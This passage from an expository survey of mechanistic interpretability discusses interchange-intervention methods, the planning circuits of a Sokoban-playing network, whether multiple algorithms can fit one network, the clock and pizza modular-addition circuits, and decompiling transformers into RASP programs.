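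4. A training procedure compares the answer with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many pairs, without ever changing the network's weights.
5. The final rotation receives a score, its interchange-intervention accuracy.

The coordinates that belong to a variable are called its subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a way to learn where each variable's coordinates should end, so researchers no longer have to choose the subspace's size by hand.

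### The hierarchical-equality experiment

The original test of distributed alignment search used a task from research on reasoning in animals and children. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The small network with four inputs described earlier solves a version of this task with weights chosen by hand. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network, representing each object as a random list of numbers, until it made no errors, even on objects that were not in its training data.

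All three high-level models in the comparison solve the task perfectly. The table gives the best scores for the first layer. Chance level is 50%.

| Variables in the high-level model | Best group of neighbouring units | Best learned rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether each pair matches | 60% | 100% |
| Whether the first pair matches | 64% | 99% |
| What the first object is | 50% | 52% |

A researcher who tested only groups of units would have concluded that the network did not compute whether the pairs match. By the third layer, all three models scored about 50%, so the network no longer kept the two comparisons in a form the method could swap.

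The researchers also tested whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" stored only the objects themselves, from which later layers could work out the match. They searched within it for the identity of the first object and scored 51%, so the network had stored the relation without the object. A BERT model trained on a different task gave the opposite result. One of its subspaces scored 100% as a record of whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the researchers could split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, so despite the perfect score, it stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

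The method searches for the rotation that scores best, so it might find structure by luck. To check this, the researchers applied it to untrained networks with random weights, whose answers were no better than guessing. The score stayed near chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A high score is therefore weaker evidence in a very wide layer than in a narrow one, and an investigator should run the search on an untrained network of the same size for comparison.

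### Making the scores more informative

A score of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is exactly right for some inputs and useless for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by finding the inputs on which the hypothesis holds. The method keeps only inputs that the network answers correctly, and links two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted answers. It then looks for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. The 2021 study of BERT had already used such links to measure how much of its data a hypothesis covered.

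In their simplest example, a small language model learned to evaluate "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R each state whether two symbols in the input match or differ. The researchers deliberately began with the crude hypothesis that a site partway through the network already held the final answer. This hypothesis scored about 78%. When they grouped the inputs, "P and Q" was false for almost all inputs in one group and true for almost all in the other.

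This explains the score, because when "P and Q" is false, the final answer is the same as R, so a site that holds only R looks as if it holds the answer. When "P and Q" is true, the answer is "true" whatever the site holds. Swaps within either group therefore succeed, and swaps between the groups fail about half the time. If P, Q and R are independent, a site that held only R would score 81% overall, close to what the researchers measured. They added "P and Q" to the high-level model as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and eventually recovered the whole formula.

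A group of inputs chosen because swaps work within it is bound to score well. Li and colleagues guard against this by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. In the logic task, the classifier could predict the group from the truth values of P, Q and R, which suggests that the boundary between the groups was real.

A score can also mislead because it comes from a limited sample of trials. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an estimate of an average over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. The result depends on both. For example, an abstraction may score well when each variable has a 10% chance of being swapped and badly when the chance is 50%, and the two scores support different claims about the network.

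If the number of trials n is fixed in advance, a standard bound puts the true average within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one, with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 trials and one point with about 18,400.

That guarantee fails if the investigator keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest kind widens the margin at 1,000 trials to 9.5 points, but a version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in his experiments. The method also lets an investigator test suspected failures more often. If a swap comes up twice as often as the stated distribution requires, each of its results counts half. When Asiaee applied the method to networks that read handwritten digits and to a circuit in the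 language model GPT-2 Small, some apparent differences between interpretability methods lacked statistical support. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so it doesn't protect against a badly chosen alignment map.

### A network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have applied probes and interventions in unusual detail to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. The network, known as a DRC, learned by trial and error from rewards, without being given a model of the game or a procedure for searching through moves. It has three layers, which it applies three times before each move, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next. Each layer's activations form 32 grids, called channels, with one activation for each square of the board.

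*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for planning. The network must form plans (sequences of possible future actions), it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

They first trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would push a box off it and, if so, in which direction the next push would go. A probe given the activations for a three-by-three patch of squares scored about 0.93 for each direction, where 1 is perfect and both misses and false alarms lower the score. The same kind of probe scored about 0.4 when given the board instead. The network's activations therefore contained information about future moves that such a probe could not get from the board.

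The researchers also tested the alternative hypothesis that the network stores a list of its upcoming moves in order. Probes for this list did only slightly better than probes that read the board, so the network seems to organise its plan by place rather than by time.

#### The effect of extra thinking time

If the network plans, more time before the first move should help it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that making the network wait for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues used probes to read planned moves from the activations during such a wait, and these moves predicted the network's later actions increasingly well.

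They also built 200 levels from 25 designs. In each level, a box sits beside a target at the entrance to a corridor. If the network pushes this box onto the target right away, it blocks the way to another box. The network solved none of these levels without extra time and the vast majority with it.

Early in a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, which gives it more time to plan even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan was worse than usual when it began a circle and improved faster than usual during one. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles.

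These results fit planning well. But extra time could help almost any gradual computation, so the results do not show that the network acts on the plan the probes decode.

#### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues next tried to alter the plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to those at the start of the long route. At the third layer, this made the network walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

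Those levels were simple and made for the purpose. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues made more precise changes on standard difficult levels and found large differences between how well a probe predicted and how much its target mattered.

| What the probe reads | Prediction score (out of 100) | Changes that had the intended effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of future box pushes | 86 | 49% |
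| Direction of the player's future steps | 72 | 7% |
| Which box the network will move next | 74 | 6% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54 | 5% |

The probe for the next box predicts about as well as the probe for the player's steps and nearly as well as the probe for box pushes, but only the interventions on box pushes had a large effect on behaviour. Some of the box-push interventions failed because the network did not push a box where it would obviously get stuck. When a trial was counted as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

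#### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that the plan was easier to read than previously assumed, because individual channels stand for directions. If a "box right" channel is active at a square, the network will push a box right from there. They inspected all 96 channels and classed 59 as path channels, which hold the future route of a box or of the player.

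Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference between the two groups.

Changing the player's path channels redirected the network in 53.2% of trials, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. The researchers attribute this difference to the probes giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. For box pushes, the rate rose from 82.5% to 86.3%, an improvement too small to be sure of.

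Because single channels hold the plan, the researchers could work out from the weights how the network builds it:

1. Some weights detect boxes, targets and the player, and activate path channels on the squares beside them.
2. Other weights extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight paths more strongly than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a path from growing. The weights that extend paths also carry these negative values back along a blocked path and erase it, so another route can take over.
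4. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers removed the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active.

To test this account, the researchers multiplied the weights in step 2 by 1.4. If those weights build the paths, strengthening them should help the network hold longer paths. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40-by-40 level. The researchers also found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

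#### Is it planning?

The network meets two of the three conditions clearly. It forms routes many moves ahead, and changing a route changes what it does.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans was weaker at first, because Bush and colleagues relied on examples in which it seemed to drop a bad route for a better one. The mechanism found later that year strengthens that evidence, because the network rejects a blocked path before moving anything. The weights that extend paths also contain part of a model of the game, since they activate the square a push would lead to.

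The evaluation is crude, though. Every step reduces the network's reward, but the activations along a path do not get weaker as the path gets longer. The network usually chooses the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

It is therefore fair to say that the network plans, as Bush and colleagues define planning, but harder to justify saying that it searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no record of each plan's value, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search in this sense. Work in 2025 found that the network forms several competing routes and chooses between them, but the choice depends partly on which route joins up first.

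## What if several algorithms fit the same network?

A high interchange-intervention accuracy supports a proposed algorithm only if rival algorithms would have scored lower. The alignment map is usually restricted to rotations, and without that restriction the rivals may score just as well. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, under five assumptions every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that solves it.

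### A map for every algorithm

Suppose the adding network reads three digits and adds a and b before c, but someone wants to show that it adds b and c first. There are 1,000 possible inputs, and each produces its own pattern of activations in the chosen layer. The false claim can be made to pass every test:

1. The map turns each pattern into a code that identifies the input, such as 123 for the input (1, 2, 3). It writes the code in two coordinates, one labelled "b + c" and one spare, so an ordinary run gives (123, 123).
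2. To find b + c, the investigator looks up the code. For 123, the table gives 5.
3. A swap copies the "b + c" coordinate from another run. With the source (4, 5, 7), the result is (457, 123), which no ordinary run produces.
4. The false algorithm takes b + c = 12 from the source and a = 1 from the base, so it predicts 13. The map therefore translates (457, 123) back into a pattern that makes the later layers output 13.

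There are 999,000 mixed combinations like this, and each needs its own pattern. Activations are real numbers, and a small enough change to a pattern leaves the answer the same, so infinitely many patterns lead to each answer. The false algorithm scores 100% because whoever built the map put the algorithm's predictions into it.

The proof repeats this construction layer by layer. Each assumption secures one part of it.

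| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | When it holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one by one | Enough unused patterns remain for all the swaps | For text and digital images, but not for inputs that can be any real number |
| Different inputs always produce different patterns in every layer | A pattern identifies its input, so the map can look up any variable | Almost always for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding; ReLU layers can violate it |
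| In every layer, some pattern leads to each possible answer | The map has somewhere to send each swap | Usually, though some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer | Each variable gets its own coordinate | For most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
| The network solves the task | The two must agree when nobody intervenes | Only after successful training |

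The theorem covers swaps whose values come from actual runs. An experimenter could also set a layer to values that no run produces, but there are uncountably many of these, so the proof doesn't extend to them.

### Perfect scores from untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small invertible neural networks as non-linear maps and compared them with linear maps.

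They began with hierarchical equality, the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the network's third layer no longer seemed to represent the two comparisons, as in the original experiment. With non-linear maps, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer. So the choice of map could change an investigator's conclusion about where the network keeps a variable. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. As training went on, the scores of simpler maps approached those of the most complex ones.

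The exception was the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object, which stayed near 50% accuracy even with non-linear maps. A map trained on 1,280,000 swaps fitted no more than 55% of those swaps, while a map trained on only 1,000 fitted over 99% of its training swaps. The trained network probably contained the information, but the map was too small to extract it for so many cases.

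The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Ana and Ben went to the market. Ben gave the apple to", a language model should continue with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the same order both times, and uses it to choose between the two names. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task, yet with non-linear maps the algorithm scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

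For the largest model, a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% later. Linear maps came close to 100% only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. Their perfect scores also depended on a weakness in the test, which used new sentences but names that had appeared in training. When the researchers tested with different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear one did fairly well.

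### What intervention adds to the old argument

Putnam claimed that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with the same behaviour. His argument relied on a similar freedom to group states, and the theorem comes close to proving his claim for neural networks. In both cases the mapping may need a separate entry for every state, and the person who writes the entries does most of the computation.

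The theorem is harder to dismiss than Putnam's mapping, however. Chalmers could object that Putnam's mapping covered only one run, but the theorem's mapping covers every input and every swap between runs, and the network does give the predicted answers. The theorem's mapping does not meet Chalmers's other requirement, that each variable have its own region of the system, because each coordinate of an unrestricted map can depend on every unit in a layer.

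Intervention still makes a practical difference because an investigator can fix the map before running the test. Putnam, by contrast, could write his table after the rock had passed through its states. The map for the untrained language model had to handle unseen names, and it failed.

### Many explanations of a tiny network

Several algorithms can fit the same network for reasons other than flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers found 56 formulas for XOR that were shallow enough for such a network.

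They first searched for circuits that computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They did not count swapping the labels 0 and 1 as a new reading.

They also started with just two of the formulas and searched the network for places where interchange interventions matched them perfectly. They found 159, including some for each formula.

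Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement because they count the same formula in a different set of units as a separate explanation. XOR also gives a wrong hypothesis few chances to fail, since apart from added noise it has only four possible inputs and so 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that richer tasks reduce the ambiguity.

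They may not help enough. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Sutter and colleagues provide good evidence for restricting maps to linear ones, because they tested networks whose algorithm they knew. They trained one network to use the formula "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and another to use "Q and (P or R)", which always gives the same answer. With linear maps, the correct formula scored about 100% in the layer where they had trained it, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

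However, a linear map misses anything the network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite research on recurrent networks that remember sequences this way. A low score could therefore mean that the map is wrong rather than the algorithm. Requiring linearity also wouldn't have singled out one explanation of the XOR network, because many of the competing explanations only involve classifying one unit at a time as high or low.

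Another option is to penalise complicated maps, so that a simple map with a score of 95% might beat an elaborate one with 100%. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies adding a layer to the map. Researchers who used probes never resolved the same argument. Penalising complicated explanations raises a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different account of a network, and report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

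Testing on unseen inputs catches maps that have memorised their training examples, but someone has to decide which inputs are different enough. New sentences that reused names from the training examples were not different enough to reveal memorisation. The test also doesn't always separate rival algorithms. In the experiment with two formulas, both did well with non-linear maps even though the test inputs were freshly drawn random numbers.

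Running the search on an untrained network, as in the original hierarchical-equality experiment, can discredit a result but can't identify which algorithm the trained network uses. If both networks score 100%, the comparison provides no information about the trained one.

Some researchers would accept several explanations if each helps people predict and control the network. In a dispute over distributed alignment search, Makelov and colleagues showed that changing a subspace can alter a network's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway, so that a successful swap misrepresents how the network usually works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allows prediction and control. Physics has a similar case, in which the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But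 accepting several explanations means giving up on saying which virtual machine the network is running, and two explanations that fit today's tests equally well may lead to different predictions about an intervention nobody has tried.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have disagreed in this way about real networks. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, and found that it placed numbers around circles and added their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock, so the answer is 1. Adding angles this way requires the network to multiply activations, which attention can do.

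Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some similar networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the midpoint between the two being added. On a clock, 10 + 3 and 12 + 1 both equal 1, and the midpoints of both pairs lie in the direction 15° clockwise from 12. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, lies on the same line, on the opposite side of the centre. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which pair of opposite "pizza slices" contains the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units.

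The pizza method works poorly when the two numbers are opposite or nearly opposite each other on the clock, because their midpoint is then at or near the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. For 10 and 3, the midpoint's distance from the centre is only 0.26 of the radius, compared with 0.97 for 12 and 1. Networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

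This weakness made it possible to tell the methods apart. Zhong and colleagues used addition modulo 59. If w is the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle, the scores that the two methods give to a possible answer c are:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Only the pizza score depends on the difference between a and b. The score for the correct answer depended on this difference in a network with constant attention, but mostly didn't in a standard transformer. When the researchers kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy also fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza account predicts.

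A further test measured how the scores responded to small changes in each input. If only the midpoint matters, moving one number's position should have the same effect as moving the other's by the same amount in the same direction. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Weak attention led to pizzas and strong attention to clocks. The switch between them was sharp, and the point where it happened shifted as networks became wider. Some networks may combine the two methods. Many used neither in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in clear circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did.

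The pizza account does not fully explain how one layer doubles the midpoint's angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by recording the layer's outputs for all possible inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) tries to explain the doubling as a form of numerical integration, in which a sum over many units approximates an integral.

### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) describes an abstract algorithm that covers both the clock and pizza algorithms. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of evenly spaced candidates, called a coset, and only 10 belongs to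 both sets.

This exact method can't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that units respond instead to "approximate cosets". An approximate coset contains a starting number and the numbers within a few steps of it in either direction, where each step adds or subtracts a fixed amount modulo 59. The size of the step depends on the unit's frequency, which is the number of times its activation rises and falls as the input goes from 0 to 58. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and a handful of frequencies together identify the right one.

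Two results support this. When the researchers renumbered the inputs according to each unit's own step, units from clocks, pizzas and ordinary multilayer networks all showed the same simple wave. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and this held in networks trained on a wide range of prime and composite moduli.

The new account describes the networks at a more abstract level, where the differences between the circuits no longer count, so it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong about the circuits. Which level is more useful depends on what someone wants to predict. The shared algorithm explains how many frequencies to expect, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong still requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza. The many networks without clear circles are also in some tension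 with a universal algorithm, although Zhong and colleagues examined how networks arrange their inputs, while McCracken and colleagues examined the responses of units deeper in the network.

### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The ways of shuffling a list also form a group, since two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks learn all such tasks by one method, which generalises the clock. The method uses a representation of the group, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements.

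According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then analysed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. For example, all the shuffles that move the first item to third place form a coset. If one shuffle does this and the next moves whatever is in third place to second, together they move the first item to second place. A network that detects enough facts of this kind can identify the answer without multiplying any matrices.

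This was strong evidence against the claim of a universal method, because the training conditions were the same and only the analysis differed. It also shows that a general theory can fit a network's outputs while misdescribing its mechanism. McCracken and colleagues now suggest that cosets could unify the two tasks, with exact cosets for shuffles and approximate ones for modular addition. They have worked this out for modular addition, but it remains a conjecture for groups in general.

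### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Both disputes were partly about whether two networks use the same algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to answer that question without first identifying the algorithm. Its principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

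Researchers can't list every network that implements a given algorithm, so they generate a sample. They start with a network and alter parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then measure how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activations into another's. If two networks share an algorithm, each should be about as similar to the other as to its own variants.

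Suppose an investigator makes 200 such comparisons. If a network's own variant is the closer match in 100 of them, the two networks are indistinguishable and their "congruity" is 1. If its own variant is closer in all 200, the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six transformers by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

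They next compared language models on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes use one circuit for this task, and that two GPT-2 models use another. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a much larger one. However, two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

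The method doesn't require guessing an algorithm, but it still depends on some of the choices that caused problems earlier. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which parts were outside the circuit, and a network may have many valid circuits. Their similarity measure allows only linear transformations. They also found that equivalence only makes sense at a chosen level of abstraction, so the clock and pizza algorithms could count as the same at one level and different at another.

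## Can a program be recovered without guessing it first?

Interchange interventions can test an algorithm only after someone has proposed it. People know several ways to add three digits, but nobody has a list of candidate algorithms for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Several research groups have therefore looked for automatic procedures that produce a program from a trained network.

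### Automata and Python from recurrent networks

The earliest attempts used recurrent networks, which read an input one symbol at a time and update an internal state, a list of numbers, after each symbol. To turn such a network into an automaton, a researcher has to decide which lists count as the same automaton state. Early methods fixed this in advance, for example by dividing the range of each number into equal intervals. With two intervals per number, a list of eight numbers gives 256 possible automaton states, and a list of 100 gives about 10³⁰.

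Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, separated states only when they had evidence of a difference. They ran Angluin's learning algorithm with the trained network as the teacher. To answer a query about a single string, they simply ran the network. It is much harder to check a whole proposed automaton, so they approximated this step:

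1. They built a crude second automaton by treating all the network's internal states as one.
2. They compared the two automata until they found a string on which the two disagreed, and ran the network on it.
3. If the learner's automaton was wrong, the string became a counterexample. If the crude automaton was wrong, they split one of its states in two.
4. They repeated this until the automata agreed or time ran out.

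Every state in the final automaton is there because some string required it. However, the two automata can agree and still differ from the network. For some networks, the automaton also grew to more than 30,000 states. The method exposed faults in some networks that had scored 100% on their training and test data without learning the intended rule, by producing strings that they got wrong.

Weiss and colleagues used a network's internal states only to search for counterexamples, so their automata describe the network's behaviour rather than its mechanism. Networks that worked like machines A and B would yield the same automaton.

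Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, made more use of the mechanism. Their procedure, MIPS, looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly and then examines its internal states, which often form a regular pattern. If the states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 along a line, for example, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, and the states equal 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. The network is apparently storing a whole number. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. MIPS translates the states into integers or bits, then searches for short formulas that reproduce the network's steps and writes them in Python.

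MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 Turbo could not solve from examples. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that a network performed perfectly, so its 30 failures were all on networks that had learned their tasks. MIPS also depends on a preference for short programs. When it assigns four clusters to pairs of bits, it keeps whichever of the 24 possible assignments gives the shortest code.

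### Networks compiled from known programs

A trained network has no source code that researchers can use to check a recovered program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know exactly what a recovery method ought to find. Sun and Toneva's handwritten transformers served the same purpose.

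Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One example program calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". The compiled network keeps 14 numbers for each character. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the character is an "x", and one holds the fraction.

Tracr reserves a separate set of directions for each variable, whereas trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. Tracr's networks also lack layer normalisation, a step in ordinary transformers that rescales each token's activations. A method could work well on compiled networks because of these simplifications and then fail on trained ones. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are not necessarily realistic, and they made some of them more realistic by training a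 compression step that squeezed the variables into fewer dimensions. Compression removed unnecessary features and left the less important ones overlapping. But a programmer had still chosen the algorithm, so these tests don't measure how often training produces one.

### From a transformer to RASP

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers of one to four layers in the ordinary way. They translated each network into a dialect of RASP, then removed as much of the program as they could.

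A program in this dialect starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. It creates further variables with three main operations:

- Select gives a score to each pair of positions, based on what they contain. For example, it can give a high score when an earlier token is the same as the current one.
- Aggregate turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average a variable over the current position and all earlier ones.
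- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately, such as keeping only the largest entry in a list.

Select and aggregate together correspond to attention, and element-wise operations correspond to the ordinary layers between attention steps. A final operation, project, turns variables into scores for possible next tokens.

A transformer adds the outputs of its parts together, which mixes their contributions. The translation separates them by creating a variable for every route that information can take through the network. Attention scores are products of sums, so the translation multiplies them out, much as (a + b)(c + d) becomes ac + ad + bc + bd. It then writes a select operation for each term. Huang and colleagues proved that, under one condition, the resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the network.

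The condition concerns layer normalisation, which divides a token's activations by a measure of how spread out they are. The effect of each contribution then depends on all the others, so the translation cannot separate them. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that replacing this divisor with a constant would have a negligible effect on the network's outputs.

The exact program is usually far too long to read. To shorten it, the researchers trained switches that replace connections in the network with constants. The training penalised changes to the output and the number of connections left. It began with whole components and moved on to finer divisions, so the researchers never had to write out the full program. They also tried to replace the remaining functions and tables of numbers with standard ones from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position".

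A decompilation counted as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counted as a match only if the program made the same prediction as the network at every position where the network had been trained to make one.

### Finding the most frequent character

Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent character in a string. One had a single layer and the other had four, and each layer had four attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism). The exact translations of the networks into programs were 56 and 16,201,616 lines long, respectively.

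The difference comes from how the variables multiply. In each layer, the four heads add four new versions of every variable, and the element-wise operations then double the total. The number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the last layer, each of the four heads can compare any of the 2,000 variables with any of the same 2,000, which accounts for 16 million lines.

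Pruning reduced both programs to the same three steps:

1. Average the tokens at all positions, with equal weights.
2. Use each character's share of the total as its score.
3. Predict the character with the highest score.

For the string "banana", ignoring the start and end markers, the shares are one half for "a", one third for "n" and one sixth for "b". The program therefore predicts "a". It needs no select operation because every position has the same weight.

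The researchers also trained ten copies of the one-layer network from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different circuits, but all ten networks gave the same program. The program leaves out details that don't matter to the algorithm, such as which head does the averaging.

A program for copying a list of distinct numbers, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, first stores the previous number next to each number in the list. After copying 14, it finds the position where the stored number is 14 and outputs the list number at that position, 23. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

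The program recovered from a network that recognised brackets nested up to four deep was less obvious. The rule depends on how many brackets are open, but averaging gives only proportions. Because the marker at the start of the input occurs exactly once, the program can use the marker's share to represent a count of one. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share. An investigator who had to propose an algorithm in advance might never have thought of this one.

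People still had to do some of the interpretation. The library supplied replacements for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the element-wise operations in the published programs. The researchers had to interpret most of the others from tables of numbers or sample inputs and outputs.

### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting. Others involved formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "never three 0s in a row". The table gives the results for the network that generalised best on each task.

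| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

Earlier theoretical work conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. Huang and colleagues take their results as support for that conjecture. They also argue that a failed decompilation is informative, because a network that doesn't generalise probably has no short program to find.

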